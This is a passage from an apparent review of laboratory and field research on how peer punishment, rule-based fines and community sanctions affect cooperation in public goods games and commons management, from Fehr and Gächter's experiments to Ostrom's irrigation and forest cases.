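Smaller shortfalls brought smaller penalties. In Fehr and Gächter's statistical model, each extra token of shortfall led to 0.42 more punishment points in fixed groups and 0.24 more in changing ones. At these groups' average incomes, each token withheld led to a loss of about 1.3 tokens in fixed groups and 0.65 in changing groups. Keeping a token gains 0.6 tokens, so the penalty was about twice the gain in fixed groups, which came close to full cooperation. In changing groups, the penalty was barely above the gain, and contributions levelled off at around 12 tokens. Fixed groups could also settle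 on a common standard over time, so the larger penalty may not fully explain their higher contributions.

Players who had contributed less than they could usually contributed more in the round after punishment reduced their income. They did so in 89% of cases in fixed groups and in 78% of cases in changing groups, even though players in changing groups then faced different people.

### Changing what a token of punishment takes

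Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, directly tested the effect of stronger punishment. They used the same four-member game, with fixed groups playing ten rounds. Each token spent on punishing took 1, 2, 3 or 4 tokens from the target, depending on the treatment, and a comparison treatment had no punishment. Each treatment had six groups.

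This ratio determines how much contributors must spend to deter free riding. To take more than 12 tokens from a lone free rider, the other three members must together spend more than 12 if each token spent removes one, but only a little over 3 if each removes four.

| Tokens taken per token spent | Average contribution | Average earnings, all ten rounds | Average earnings, last five rounds | Tokens lost to punishment per token withheld |
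|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.7 | 22.8 | 21.1 | None |
| 1 | 8.1 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 23.9 | 25.3 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 26.2 | 29.1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 0.57 |

Contributions rose with each increase in the number of tokens that one token spent on punishment removed from the punished member. Over time, contributions fell when that number was one, stayed about level when it was two, and rose when it was three or four. Only punishment at ratios of three and four raised earnings significantly over the ten rounds. The published version, *A comparative statics analysis of punishment in public-good experiments* (2007), concludes that punishment reduces welfare when its effectiveness falls below a threshold.

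The last column shows the total income that targets lost divided by the total tokens that members withheld. Members gain 0.6 from each token they withhold. The average penalty per withheld token was well below that gain in the two weaker versions and close to it in the two stronger ones, where cooperation grew, as the deterrence condition predicts. However, this figure is partly a result of cooperation as well as a cause, because it rises when members withhold less. The firmer evidence is that contributions rose with the ratio, which Nikiforakis and Normann set themselves.

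Members who contributed less than the rest of their group lost more than these averages suggest. Across the four versions, Nikiforakis and Normann's estimates imply that for each token of shortfall, punishment by the other three members took away about 1.1 tokens in total, nearly twice what the member gained by withholding it. But members mainly punished people for contributing less than the others. If everyone contributes 3 tokens, nobody is punished for withholding the other 17. A penalty larger than the gain can therefore hold members to their group's standard even when that standard is low. In the version where each token spent on punishment took two from the person punished, one group contributed an average of 19.3 tokens and another only 5.3.

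Members spent less on punishment when it was stronger. They spent 300 tokens in total when each token spent took one from the target, and 102 when each took four. Targets lost the most income when each token took three, so beyond that point members used the stronger punishment to save money rather than to impose larger penalties.

### Punishing contributors and punishing back

Besides free riders, group members sometimes punish people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, which researchers call *antisocial punishment*. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared groups in 16 cities and found that members punished high contributors in many of the cities, though much more in some than in others. Fehr and Gächter suggest several explanations, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than the others, and revenge on the people most likely to have punished earlier.

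Antisocial punishment, the punishment of cooperators, weakens deterrence in the same way as an enforcer's false alarms, because deterrence depends on how much more a cheat loses than a cooperator. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, measured both losses in groups of four where each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Members who contributed less than their group's average lost 2.4 tokens a round to punishment, and the rest lost 0.45. The difference of about 2 tokens is enough to cancel the gain from withholding three or four tokens, but no more.

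In most experiments members can't retaliate, because they don't know who punished them. Kamei and Tabero let anyone who had lost income in the punishment step pay straight afterwards to reduce their punishers' income, again by three tokens for each one spent. The experiment ran for 15 rounds at the University of York and involved 336 students. Some made decisions alone, and others in teams of three that discussed each choice in an online chat.

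Members who punished low contributors lost 1.9 tokens on average to retaliation, while those who punished higher contributors lost 2.6. The difference was not statistically significant, so punishing low contributors was not clearly safer. Punishment raised contributions and earnings slightly, but neither increase was significant. The chat records suggest that teams retaliated out of anger. According to Nikiforakis and Normann, in an earlier experiment by Nikiforakis with a similar retaliation step, retaliation significantly reduced cooperation and left groups with less than they would have earned without any punishment.

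### Early losses and later gains

Even when punishment works, it lowers a group's earnings at first. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Punishment began to raise earnings in the fourth round for groups with fixed membership and in the ninth for groups whose membership changed. By the last round, the gain was about 20% for fixed groups and 10% for changing groups. Members punished each other less often as contributions rose, while contributions in groups without punishment fell towards zero.

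A ten-round experiment can therefore make punishment look worse than a longer one would. In the weakest version of Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, groups with punishment earned about 2.6 tokens a round less than groups without it in the first five rounds, and about 1.6 more in the last five. At that rate they would have recovered their losses by round 13, but their contributions were falling, so the advantage might not have lasted.

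Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran the game for 50 rounds in 2008 and found that groups with punishment did better over the long run. Engelmann and Nikiforakis explain that the case for punishment in long games is that cooperation rises and members need to punish less. This applies to groups that stay together, because a group whose members keep changing may have to pay the early cost of punishment repeatedly. Fehr and Gächter's changing groups took more than twice as long as their fixed groups before punishment left them better off.

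### When people can choose their group

If groups with punishment eventually earn more, people should prefer to join them. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with seven populations of 12 people. At the start of each of 30 rounds, everyone chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions could spend one token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one token. Everyone could see both groups' average results before choosing again.

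Only 37% of participants chose sanctions in the first round, and they earned less than the others (39 tokens compared with 44). They earned more from the sixth round on, and by the last round 93% of participants had joined them.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 participants, using the original software and instructions. The table shows the last round, and the first figure in each pair is for the group with sanctions.

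| Laboratory | Share choosing sanctions | Contributions with and without sanctions | Earnings with and without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 and 3.2 | 51.4 and 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 and 2.0 | 50.1 and 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 and 2.1 | 49.1 and 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 and 1.3 | 45.3 and 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 and 3.4 | 50.6 and 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 and 2.4 | 45.8 and 41.4 |
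| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 and 3.0 | 48.0 and 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 and 2.2 | 42.6 and 41.3 |

Five laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. Oxford and Warsaw did not, because the difference in earnings there was not significant, and in Oxford too few people chose sanctions.

The result is striking because a cheater gains more in a large group. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 whatever the group size, so in a group of 12 each token returned only 0.13 to its contributor. Withholding 20 tokens therefore gained 17.3, compared with 12 in a group of four. The other members had to spend about six tokens between them on punishment to outweigh that gain. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that punishment loses much, but not all, of its effect when each member's return shrinks as the group grows.

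The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because group members could also reward each other. The people who chose sanctions early may have been more cooperative to begin with, but that can't explain the cooperation in a group that nearly everyone eventually joined. Lo Iacono and colleagues note that nobody knows how expensive punishing could become before groups with sanctions lost their advantage.

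### Varying fourteen features at once

More than 2,500 papers have examined how punishment affects cooperation in public goods games, according to MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026). Most change one or two features and hold the rest fixed, so their results are hard to combine. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues instead varied 14 features together across 360 conditions, with 7,100 participants recruited online.

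Alsobay and colleagues paired each game that allowed punishment with an otherwise identical one that didn't. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. The return per token ranged from 0.06 to 0.7, and each coin spent on punishing took one to four coins from the target. The games also varied in whether members could chat, reward each other, or see what the others earned.

The preprint *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes two rounds of data collection. The first covered 320 conditions, usually with one game each, and the second tested 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 games each. To compare different games, the team measured the share of the possible benefit from cooperation that each group obtained after subtracting the cost of punishing. A score of 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes or punishes, and 1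 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

In the first round of data collection, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the maximum but lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63. In the four-member game, that would be a fall from about 28.5 to 27.6 tokens per member. In the second round, contributions rose by a similar amount with punishment and the score fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, a fall that could be due to chance.

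The effect of punishment varied widely around these averages. In the first round of data collection, it ranged from a 43% improvement in the score (from 0.56 to 0.80) to a 44% reduction (from 0.78 to 0.44). The team had to group similar conditions together to estimate these effects, and the most extreme of many noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated. In the more precise second round, the largest reduction was again 44%, but the largest improvement was 29%.

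Alsobay and colleagues then trained a statistical model on the first set of games and used it to predict how well groups in the second set would do with punishment. The model explained about half of the variation. They gave the same task to 53 experts and 500 members of the public. None of them did better than the model, and the experts were no more accurate than the public.

The team ranked the features by shuffling the values of one feature at a time among the test games and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling communication had by far the largest effect, increasing the model's error by 60%. Punishment consistently worked better when members could chat. They could use the chat to agree on what to contribute and whom to punish, although the experiment didn't test whether this was the reason.

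The next most important feature, with an 18% increase in error, was whether members' tokens started in their own accounts or in the common pot. It was followed by whether members could contribute any amount or had to contribute all or nothing, how long the game was (11.5%), whether members could see each other's earnings, and whether they could give rewards (4.6%).

The effects of several of these features depended on other features. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only when members could communicate. Starting with the tokens in the pot helped when members could withdraw any amount, but did harm when they had to leave all of them or none.

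The ratio of what a punishment took to what it cost ranked last, with an effect on the predictions barely different from zero. This seems to contradict Nikiforakis and Normann, who found that the same ratio determined whether cooperation failed or became nearly complete. One reason may be that the groups in the larger study had less room to improve. They already averaged about 0.71 on the 0-to-1 scale without punishment, while Nikiforakis and Normann's groups scored only 0.23 without punishment and 0.67 when each token took four. The ranking also rests on 20 pairs of test conditions, and Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in how the ratio affected the first set of games.

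The ratio sets the price of taking a token from someone, but members decide how many tokens to take, so the ratio does not fix the size of the penalty either. In Nikiforakis and Normann's groups, the average loss per token withheld barely changed when the ratio rose from three to four. The price of punishment can therefore rank low even if cooperation depends heavily on whether penalties exceed the gain from cheating.

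## Laboratory experiments with penalties set by a rule or an authority

When group members punish each other, they decide how much a cheater loses. To test a penalty of a chosen size, an experimenter has to fix it by a rule instead. In most of these experiments, a computer applies the rule using a complete record of who contributed what, so the penalty is certain and members have nobody to retaliate against.

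Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment fell between the two methods. Members first played a public goods game and then paid into a punishment fund, which took money from whoever had contributed least. Andreoni and Gee (2012) report in *Gun for hire* that members contributed more when they had such a fund, but earned more only under some of the cost schemes Yamagishi tried. The penalty depended on how much members later paid into the fund, not on how much the lowest contributor had withheld, so a would-be cheat had to guess its size when choosing a contribution.

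### The hired gun

In the hired gun mechanism, an enforcer punishes only the worst contributor, with a penalty announced in advance. Its designers had in mind everyday enforcement, such as police on a busy motorway, who tend to stop the fastest car. A speeding driver therefore only has to avoid being the fastest.

In Andreoni and Gee's experiment, each of four members has 5 tokens. A member earns $3 for each token they keep, while every member earns $2 for each token given to the group, so keeping a token earns its owner $1 more than giving it. Each member earns $15 if all four keep everything and $40 if all four give everything. The member who gives the least pays $3 for each token they kept beyond what the second-lowest contributor kept, plus another $3. If all four keep the same number of tokens, each pays $3, unless all four gave everything.

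Suppose the members keep 5, 3, 0 and 0 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Income before the fine | Fine | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $39 | $9 | $30 |
| 3 | $33 | None | $33 |
| 0 | $24 | None | $24 |
| 0 | $24 | None | $24 |

After the fine, the lowest contributor earns $3 less than the second lowest, but still $6 more than the two members who gave everything. That member would have earned more, $36, by keeping two tokens instead of five, because the fine would then have fallen on the member who kept three.

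Andreoni and Gee rule out choices one at a time to show that full contribution is the only equilibrium. A member who keeps all five tokens always has the lowest contribution, alone or in a tie, and so always pays a fine. Whatever they expect the others to do, they would earn more on average by keeping fewer. For example, if the others also keep everything, giving one token costs the member $1 but avoids a $3 fine. So no member who cares only about income will keep five. But if nobody keeps five, anyone who keeps four must have the lowest contribution, and the same reasoning rules out four, then three, two and one. If all the others give everything, a member who keeps one token gains $1 and pays $6.

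The fine can be smaller than the gain from keeping every token. When all four members keep everything, each pays only $3, although a member gains $5 by keeping five tokens instead of giving them. The fine still works because a member can escape it by giving one token, so it only has to exceed the $1 that the token is worth to a member who keeps it.

Andreoni and Gee tested the rule on 48 people, in four sessions of 12, and reshuffled the groups every round. Participants first played ten rounds without the rule and heard about it only afterwards, so they were used to free riding when it was introduced. Groups achieved 27% of the possible benefit from cooperation without the rule and 91.2% with it. Average earnings after fines rose from $21.84 to $36.77. Fines averaged about $1 per member per round, and three of the sessions had none in the last three rounds.

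Contributions jumped as soon as the rule began. Every group played without the rule first, so part of that jump could have come from starting a new game. But in Andreoni and Gee's later experiments, some groups started again after ten rounds with the same form of peer punishment as before. Their average contribution rose only from 2.1 tokens to 2.3, compared with a rise from 1.6 to 4.6 when the hired gun was introduced.

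The remaining session did less well. Four of its 12 members failed at least twice to give more in the round after a fine, while the other three sessions had one such member in total. These four may not have minded the fine, or may not have understood how to avoid it. This was also the first session Andreoni and Gee ran, when they had less practice explaining the game.

A stubborn member also weakens the rule's effect on everyone else. If one member keeps all five tokens every round, the others do best by keeping four, because that member always pays the fine. Andreoni and Gee see this as a safeguard, since it keeps the fine small. In the weakest session, fines took only about 8% of earnings.

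### Paying for the rule

Andreoni and Gee (2011), in *Gun For Hire*, tested whether people would pay to live under such a rule. Before each round, they gave each group member up to $1 to put towards it. If the group's payments reached $2, the rule applied for that round. Otherwise, everyone got their money back.

Groups paid for the rule 85% of the time when it was the only punishment available, and 72% of the time when members could also punish each other. They usually paid more than the $2 it cost, although they lost the excess. Some members left others to pay, and about 36% of individual payments were zero when peer punishment was also available. Enough members still paid because the rule cost the group only $2 for a possible gain of $100, and because they got their money back if it did not come into force.

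The table combines these results with those for the imposed rule. Earnings include small fixed payments, and the figures for groups that could hire the rule include rounds in which they didn't hire it.

| First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | Average contribution (of 5 tokens) | Lost to punishment and hiring, per member | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | Rule imposed | 4.57 | $1.06 | $37.28 |
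| No punishment | Rule for hire | 4.16 | $1.35 | $35.44 |
| No punishment | Peer punishment | 4.11 | $5.86 | $30.69 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment and rule for hire | 3.67 | $2.45 | $31.87 |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishment | 2.33 | $4.74 | $22.89 |

After ten rounds without punishment, peer punishment and the rule for hire led to almost the same contributions. Groups earned more with the rule because they lost less to punishment. Taking a dollar from a member used up about 74 cents in hiring payments under the rule, compared with 33 cents under peer punishment, but the rule took far fewer dollars. Its advantage shrank in the last five rounds, as groups with peer punishment caught up.

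When members could punish each other or hire the rule, and hired the rule, they mostly stopped punishing each other, and had stopped entirely by the nineteenth round. Andreoni and Gee suggest, but didn't test, that people may punish because they want justice done and are content to let someone else do it. They also warn that a human enforcer, unlike a computer following a formula, might abuse the power.

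### Softer versions of the fine

Liu, Riyanto and Zhang (2019), in *Firing the Right Bullets*, divided the hired gun's fine into parts to find out how much of it is necessary. The lowest contributor always pays back the difference between their contribution and the second lowest. They also pay a surcharge, which leaves them with less than the second-lowest contributor rather than the same amount. A separate tie fine applies when all four members contribute the same amount but less than their full endowment.

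As in the original experiment, members gained a third of a token for each token they withheld. When all four members tie, one of them can escape the tie fine by giving one more token, so in theory the tie fine must exceed a third of a token. The surcharge can be zero, because the worst contributor already pays back one token for each token of undercutting, three times the gain from withholding it.

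Liu and colleagues tested seven versions of the experiment on 332 participants in Singapore. One version repeated the original, with 5 tokens per member. In the other six, each member had 20 tokens, which made it harder to reach full contribution by chance. The table gives the fines in the model's units, where a token is worth 1.

| Tokens per member | Tie fine | Surcharge | Average contribution without the rule | Average contribution with the rule | Groups in which all gave everything |
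|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 26% | 98% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 36% | 95% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 94% | 40.0% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 91% | 36.7% |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 32% | 81% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 24% | 72% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 24% | 80% | 20.9% |

Halving the tie fine, or both fines, did not significantly change contributions. Without the surcharge, contributions should in theory have risen to 100%, but they fell by about 1.6 percentage points a round, though they were still much higher than without any rule. Without the tie fine, groups could in theory have settled on any level of contribution, but they almost never settled on a low one, and contributions stayed near 80%. Each version had only four sessions, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

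The surcharge may matter because it makes a profitable response easier to find. Suppose a member gives one token less than each of the other three. With the full surcharge, it increases its income by giving anything from one to five tokens more. Without the surcharge, only an increase of one or two tokens can raise its income, and with the larger fine for ties, only an increase of exactly two can. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who don't find one of these few profitable increases may give less instead. Contributions declined in the same way when the researchers simulated players who learn by trial and error.

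### A fixed fine, barely above the gain

The hired gun's fine changes with the members' choices. Kamijo, Nihonsugi and colleagues (2011), in *Sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas*, instead kept the fine at 12 tokens and varied how much members had to contribute to avoid it. The 184 participants, students at Waseda University in Japan, played in fixed groups of four for 15 rounds. Each member had 24 tokens a round. Every token put in the pot returned 0.35 tokens to each member, so a member gained 0.65 tokens by withholding one.

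When the required contribution was 12 tokens, a member who gave nothing gained 7.8, and the fine was about one and a half times the gain. At 18 tokens the gain was 11.7, and the fine barely exceeded it. At 24 tokens the gain was 15.6, and the fine was too small to deter. Each group had either an *absolute* rule, which fined everyone below the requirement, or a *relative* rule, which fined only the lowest contributor below the requirement, or all those tied for lowest.

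| Required contribution | Fine relative to the gain | Contribution, absolute rule | Contribution, relative rule | Earnings, absolute rule | Earnings, relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 154% | 12.5 | 12.3 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| 18 | 103% | 15.9 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 26.6 |
| 24 | 77% | 6.6 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 26.9 |

Under the absolute rule, groups facing the fine that was too small earned less than the 24 tokens per member they would have earned with no rule and no contributions. Members paid the fine in 79% of cases, losing an average of more than 9 tokens each per round. If the authority had returned the fines to the group, average earnings would have been about 26.6 tokens, so most of the harm came from destroying the fines.

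In theory, the 18-token requirement is the best one, and everyone should meet it and earn 31.2. Four of the eight groups under the absolute rule contributed at that level, but the others contributed much less, and the average fell over time. In the last five rounds, these groups earned less than those required to give only 12 tokens, where cooperation held steady. A fine 3% above the gain from cheating therefore sustained cooperation less reliably than one 54% above it, even though the computer caught every cheat.

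Kamijo and colleagues attribute the failure to envy. Suppose one member gives nothing while the other three meet the requirement of 18 tokens. The free rider earns 24 + 0.35 × 54 − 12 = 30.9, slightly less than the 31.2 from contributing, but the contributors earn only 24 − 18 + 0.35 × 54 = 24.9. They can see that the free rider earns more, and may copy or refuse to support the free rider. When the requirement is 12 tokens, the contributors have no reason for envy, because the fine equals the amount withheld and all four members earn 24.6.

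Members' contributions in the next round fit this explanation. When the requirement was 18 tokens, they contributed 18.1 on average after a round in which every other member had given something, and 9.1 after a round in which at least one had given nothing. When it was 12 tokens, the averages were 12.6 and 11.2. However, some of this difference could arise because groups with many free riders stay that way.

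A simpler explanation is that the incentive was tiny. A member who cheated lost 0.3 tokens under the higher requirement and 4.2 under the lower one. People who are careless, or slow to work out their best choice, are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. In evolutionary models, too, penalties must be larger when players respond weakly to differences in earnings. The experiment can't separate this explanation from envy, because raising the requirement changed both the incentive and the gap between cheats and contributors.

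If envy is the cause, the authority could do better by hiding what each member gave and earned, as Kamijo and colleagues suggest. Members need that information to punish each other, but an authority can punish them without sharing it.

When the fine was too small to deter, the relative rule worked much better than the absolute one. Under the absolute rule, a member who falls short pays 12 tokens whether they give 23 or nothing, so they have no reason to give anything. Under the relative rule, each extra token a member gives reduces their chance of being the lowest contributor. In equilibrium, members choose at random between 0 and 18 tokens and give about 13.4 on average, close to the 14.6 that participants gave.

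The same feature is a weakness when the fine is large enough. If one member gives nothing and two others meet the requirement of 18 tokens, the fourth can earn almost 36 by giving a single token, compared with 24.9 by giving 18. In six of the eight groups with this rule and requirement, at least one member gave less than 18, and none of those groups returned to full compliance.

### Fines that members choose

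In a 2006 paper, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld compared public goods games with no fine, a mild fine and a severe one. The mild fine was small enough that each member would still have earned more by free riding. It had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose substantially when groups adopted it in a referendum.

Tyran and Feld propose that a vote for the fine leads people to expect others to cooperate, and that people tend to obey a rule they expect others to obey. Groups that vote for a fine may also contain more people who were willing to cooperate anyway. Kamijo and colleagues propose that people obey many poorly enforced laws because the police can usually catch only the worst offenders, so whether someone is punished depends on how their behaviour compares with other people's. This would not explain why the same fine works better after a vote.

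Letting groups choose the rule doesn't always raise contributions. In Andreoni and Gee's experiments, contributions were not significantly higher when groups chose the hired-gun mechanism than when the experimenters imposed it. This may be because the fine already made full contribution the best policy, leaving little room for improvement. But Matthias Sutter and colleagues found higher contributions under systems that participants had chosen. In Uganda, Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman found that people cooperated more under an enforcer they had elected.

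People also seem able to choose effective penalties. When Louis Putterman, Tyran and Kenju Kamei let participants vote on the details of a system of fines in 2011, most learned to choose one that solved the free-rider problem. Later experiments by the same researchers and Thomas Markussen found that people prefer to punish each other informally if a formal system is expensive. The hired gun, which groups readily chose, cost them only a small fraction of what they stood to gain.

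### Inspectors who decide when to inspect

Unlike a computer that enforces a rule regardless of expense, the enforcer in the inspection game inspects only when it is worthwhile. Theory predicts that a heavier penalty in this game will reduce inspections and leave cheating unchanged. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested this prediction in 2009 with an experiment in which some participants could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them and earned a reward for catching a thief.

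In Rauhut's experiment, heavier penalties reduced inspections, as Tsebelis had predicted, but they also reduced theft, as Becker's theory implies. Inspections didn't fall by enough to cancel the effect of the heavier penalty on thieves. Rauhut and Marcel Junker explained this with simulated players who use their opponents' past choices to predict what they will do next, instead of calculating the equilibrium. These players respond to a heavier penalty much as the participants did. Tsebelis's equilibrium could still hold in the long run, since a laboratory session gives inspectors little time to adjust.

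## Field studies of communities that police themselves

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compares villages and irrigation groups in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines whose members share pasture, forest or water under their own rules. The youngest institution is more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000, so these communities have had far longer than laboratory participants to learn how penalties work. Members had strong reasons to cheat. For example, a Spanish farmer who stole water in a dry season might save his whole crop. Yet most people kept to the rules, even though fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a cheat could gain.

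| Community | Who watched | Penalties | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castellón, Spain (irrigation, 1400s) | Guards and other farmers | A few pennies at most | About 200 recorded water thefts a year in 25,000 opportunities |
| Mountain villages, Japan (forest and meadow) | Patrols, often on horseback | From cash or sake up to banishment | Very high, but nobody counted |
| Bacarra-Vintar, Philippines (irrigation) | Work teams building side by side | From fines up to expulsion and loss of land | 94% attendance at compulsory work |
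| Törbel, Switzerland (alpine pasture) | An official, when the cows arrived | Substantial fines, half of which the official kept | No overgrazing |

Following the rules could take a lot of work. In the Philippine case, a river destroyed the irrigators' dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock every rainy season, sometimes three or four times. In 1980 the average member owed about 39 days of unpaid work and missed just over two of them.

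Ostrom draws eight design principles from these cases. The community knows who may use the resource, the rules suit local conditions, and most users can help change them. Users can settle disputes easily, the state lets them organise, and large systems have several layers of organisation. The other two principles concern enforcement. The monitors are users or answer to the users, and the community imposes *graduated sanctions*, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. She calls the list speculative and doesn't claim that every principle is necessary.

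### The fine books of Castellón

The best figures come from Castellón, near Valencia, where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. The historian Thomas Glick found 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. About 42% of the cases involved taking water illegally, and most of the others involved damage or waste, such as flooding a road.

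Ostrom uses these books to estimate how often farmers stole. About 1,000 households each had some 25 opportunities a year, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of the opportunities. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers would have stolen at only 3.2% of opportunities. The estimate treats every turn in the rotation as equally tempting, but farmers had much more to gain from stealing in a drought.

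If guards caught one theft in four, and thieves kept the water, a fine had to exceed four times the value of the water to deter a farmer who cared only about money. The actual fines were far lower. The community's rules allowed much higher ones, but officials set each fine according to the offence, the state of the economy and probably what the farmer could afford.

### Why a small fine might be enough

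In some of these communities, cheats lost more than the fine. Japanese patrols also took the illegal harvest, the tools and the horse, and the owner had to pay the village to get the tools and horse back. If a patrol catches 95% of cheats and confiscates what they took, a fine of little more than 5% of the gain is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average.

Irrigation rotations can also make detection almost certain. A farmer in Valencia waits beside the canal for his turn, so he sees whether the farmer before him takes too long, and he has good reason to object. Fishers in Alanya rotate through their fishing sites and detect cheats in the same way. In these cases, a small fine is consistent with the deterrence condition. This reasoning doesn't explain Castellón if many thieves there went unnoticed and kept the water.

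Ostrom argues that a fine also reassures people. She borrows the term *quasi-voluntary compliance* from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argues that taxpayers pay willingly when they believe others are paying too, and that they believe this because the state can force those who refuse. A fined farmer learns that other thieves are likely to be caught, so he need not fear being the only one who obeys. Farmers who watch their neighbours learn the same thing, which gives them a private reason to monitor and eases the second-order free-rider problem. But an otherwise reliable member who is in trouble could come to resent a heavy fine.

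Two-thirds of the people fined in Castellón in a given year were fined only once, as this explanation predicts, but the same would happen if few farmers faced an emergency twice in a year. The explanation fits the Japanese village of Yamanaka less well. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone there took wood illegally and knew that the others did too. Witnesses kept quiet out of sympathy. If people obeyed only because others did, the villagers should have stripped the forest, but they took only what they desperately needed. They seem to have cared whether the cheating would last, as well as how common it was.

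Loss of standing could also have hurt a farmer more than a small fine. These farmers expected to live beside the same families for life and to leave their land to their children. Valencia's water court hears cases every Thursday outside the cathedral, in front of onlookers. But nobody has measured how much a bad reputation harmed a farmer, and without a measurement this explanation can be made to fit any fine, however small. Not every offence brings disgrace, either. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once caught thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. The thirty thought the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. The village settled the matter with donations to the school.

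The threat of heavier penalties could keep cheating rare even if the first fine deters nobody. Suppose a farmer has a 50% chance of being caught each time he steals, the first two fines are trivial, and being caught a third time brings expulsion. A purely selfish farmer would steal until he had been caught twice and then stop, which takes four thefts on average. Over 40 years with 25 turns a year, he would steal on 0.4% of his turns.

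This reasoning fits the Japanese villages, whose written codes set escalating penalties, better than it fits Castellón. In Castellón, expulsion came slowly, if it was a real threat. About 12% of the repeat offenders there committed more than five offences in a single year, and one quarrelsome farmer faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486.

A community may also choose not to deter every theft. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* describes research on trials of farmers in Mula, in south-eastern Spain, and argues that allowing some offences can make people better off. For example, if stolen water saves a crop worth 100 and costs the neighbours 20, a fine of 30 is low enough that the desperate farmer still steals, but high enough to stop anyone who would gain only 25. The fine can still rise for repeat offenders to deter habitual theft.

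The communities also changed how closely they watched. When a severe drought made stealing water unusually profitable in the Japanese village of Shiwa, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended. They raised the chance of detection rather than relying on a larger fine.

### Why some theft persists

Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modelled this kind of mutual watching in 1991. In their model, a farmer taking his turn at the water chooses whether to take too much, and the farmers waiting behind him choose whether to check. Some theft persists in equilibrium whenever checking takes effort, because nobody would check if nobody stole.

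When only one farmer is waiting, this is the inspection game that Tsebelis used. Suppose the extra water is worth 10, a check costs 1 and always catches a thief, and an unnoticed theft costs the waiting farmer 10. A caught thief loses the water and pays a fine. The other farmer then steals 10% of the time, whatever the fine.

Theft can increase when several farmers are waiting, because each would rather another did the checking. The table gives the theft rate if each loses 10 from an unnoticed theft, any one of them can stop a theft, and all check with the same probability.

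| Waiting farmers | Theft rate with a fine of 2 | Theft rate with a fine of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 14% |
| 5 | 42% | 17% |

A larger fine now reduces theft, because less checking is needed to deter it and the farmers have less checking to leave to one another. Five farmers can also return the theft rate to 10% without raising the fine if they agree that only the next in line will check. Under a rotation, this job naturally falls to the next farmer, who is already at the gate and loses most if the current turn overruns. Another remedy, used in Castellón, was to give a third of each fine to the accuser and the rest to the irrigation community's chief officer. This made catching thieves more profitable, so it should have reduced theft.

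### Survivors and failures

Ostrom chose these cases because they had lasted, which limits what we can conclude from them. Suppose 80 of 100 villages use graduated fines, the fines make no difference, and one village in ten survives. About eight of the ten survivors will have graduated fines, and a researcher who visits only survivors could mistake a common custom for a cause of survival. Ostrom therefore also examines communities that failed, including some where disputes became violent or the resource deteriorated. Even so, a village may have kept good rules because it was prosperous and peaceful, rather than the reverse.

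Comparing these communities refutes the claims that cooperation always requires outside enforcement and that a first fine must match the gain from cheating, but it can't show how much cheating a larger fine would have prevented.

Later researchers studied wider samples. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found the design principles well supported, though they split three of them into more precise parts. In 2005, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Elinor Ostrom compared 178 groups of forest users. Forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored and enforced the rules, whether or not the group was formally organised or had strong social ties. These samples include failures, but only among communities that someone chose to study. *Institutions and Collective Action in Irrigation Systems* (1989), which draws on 47 earlier case studies,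 has the same limit.

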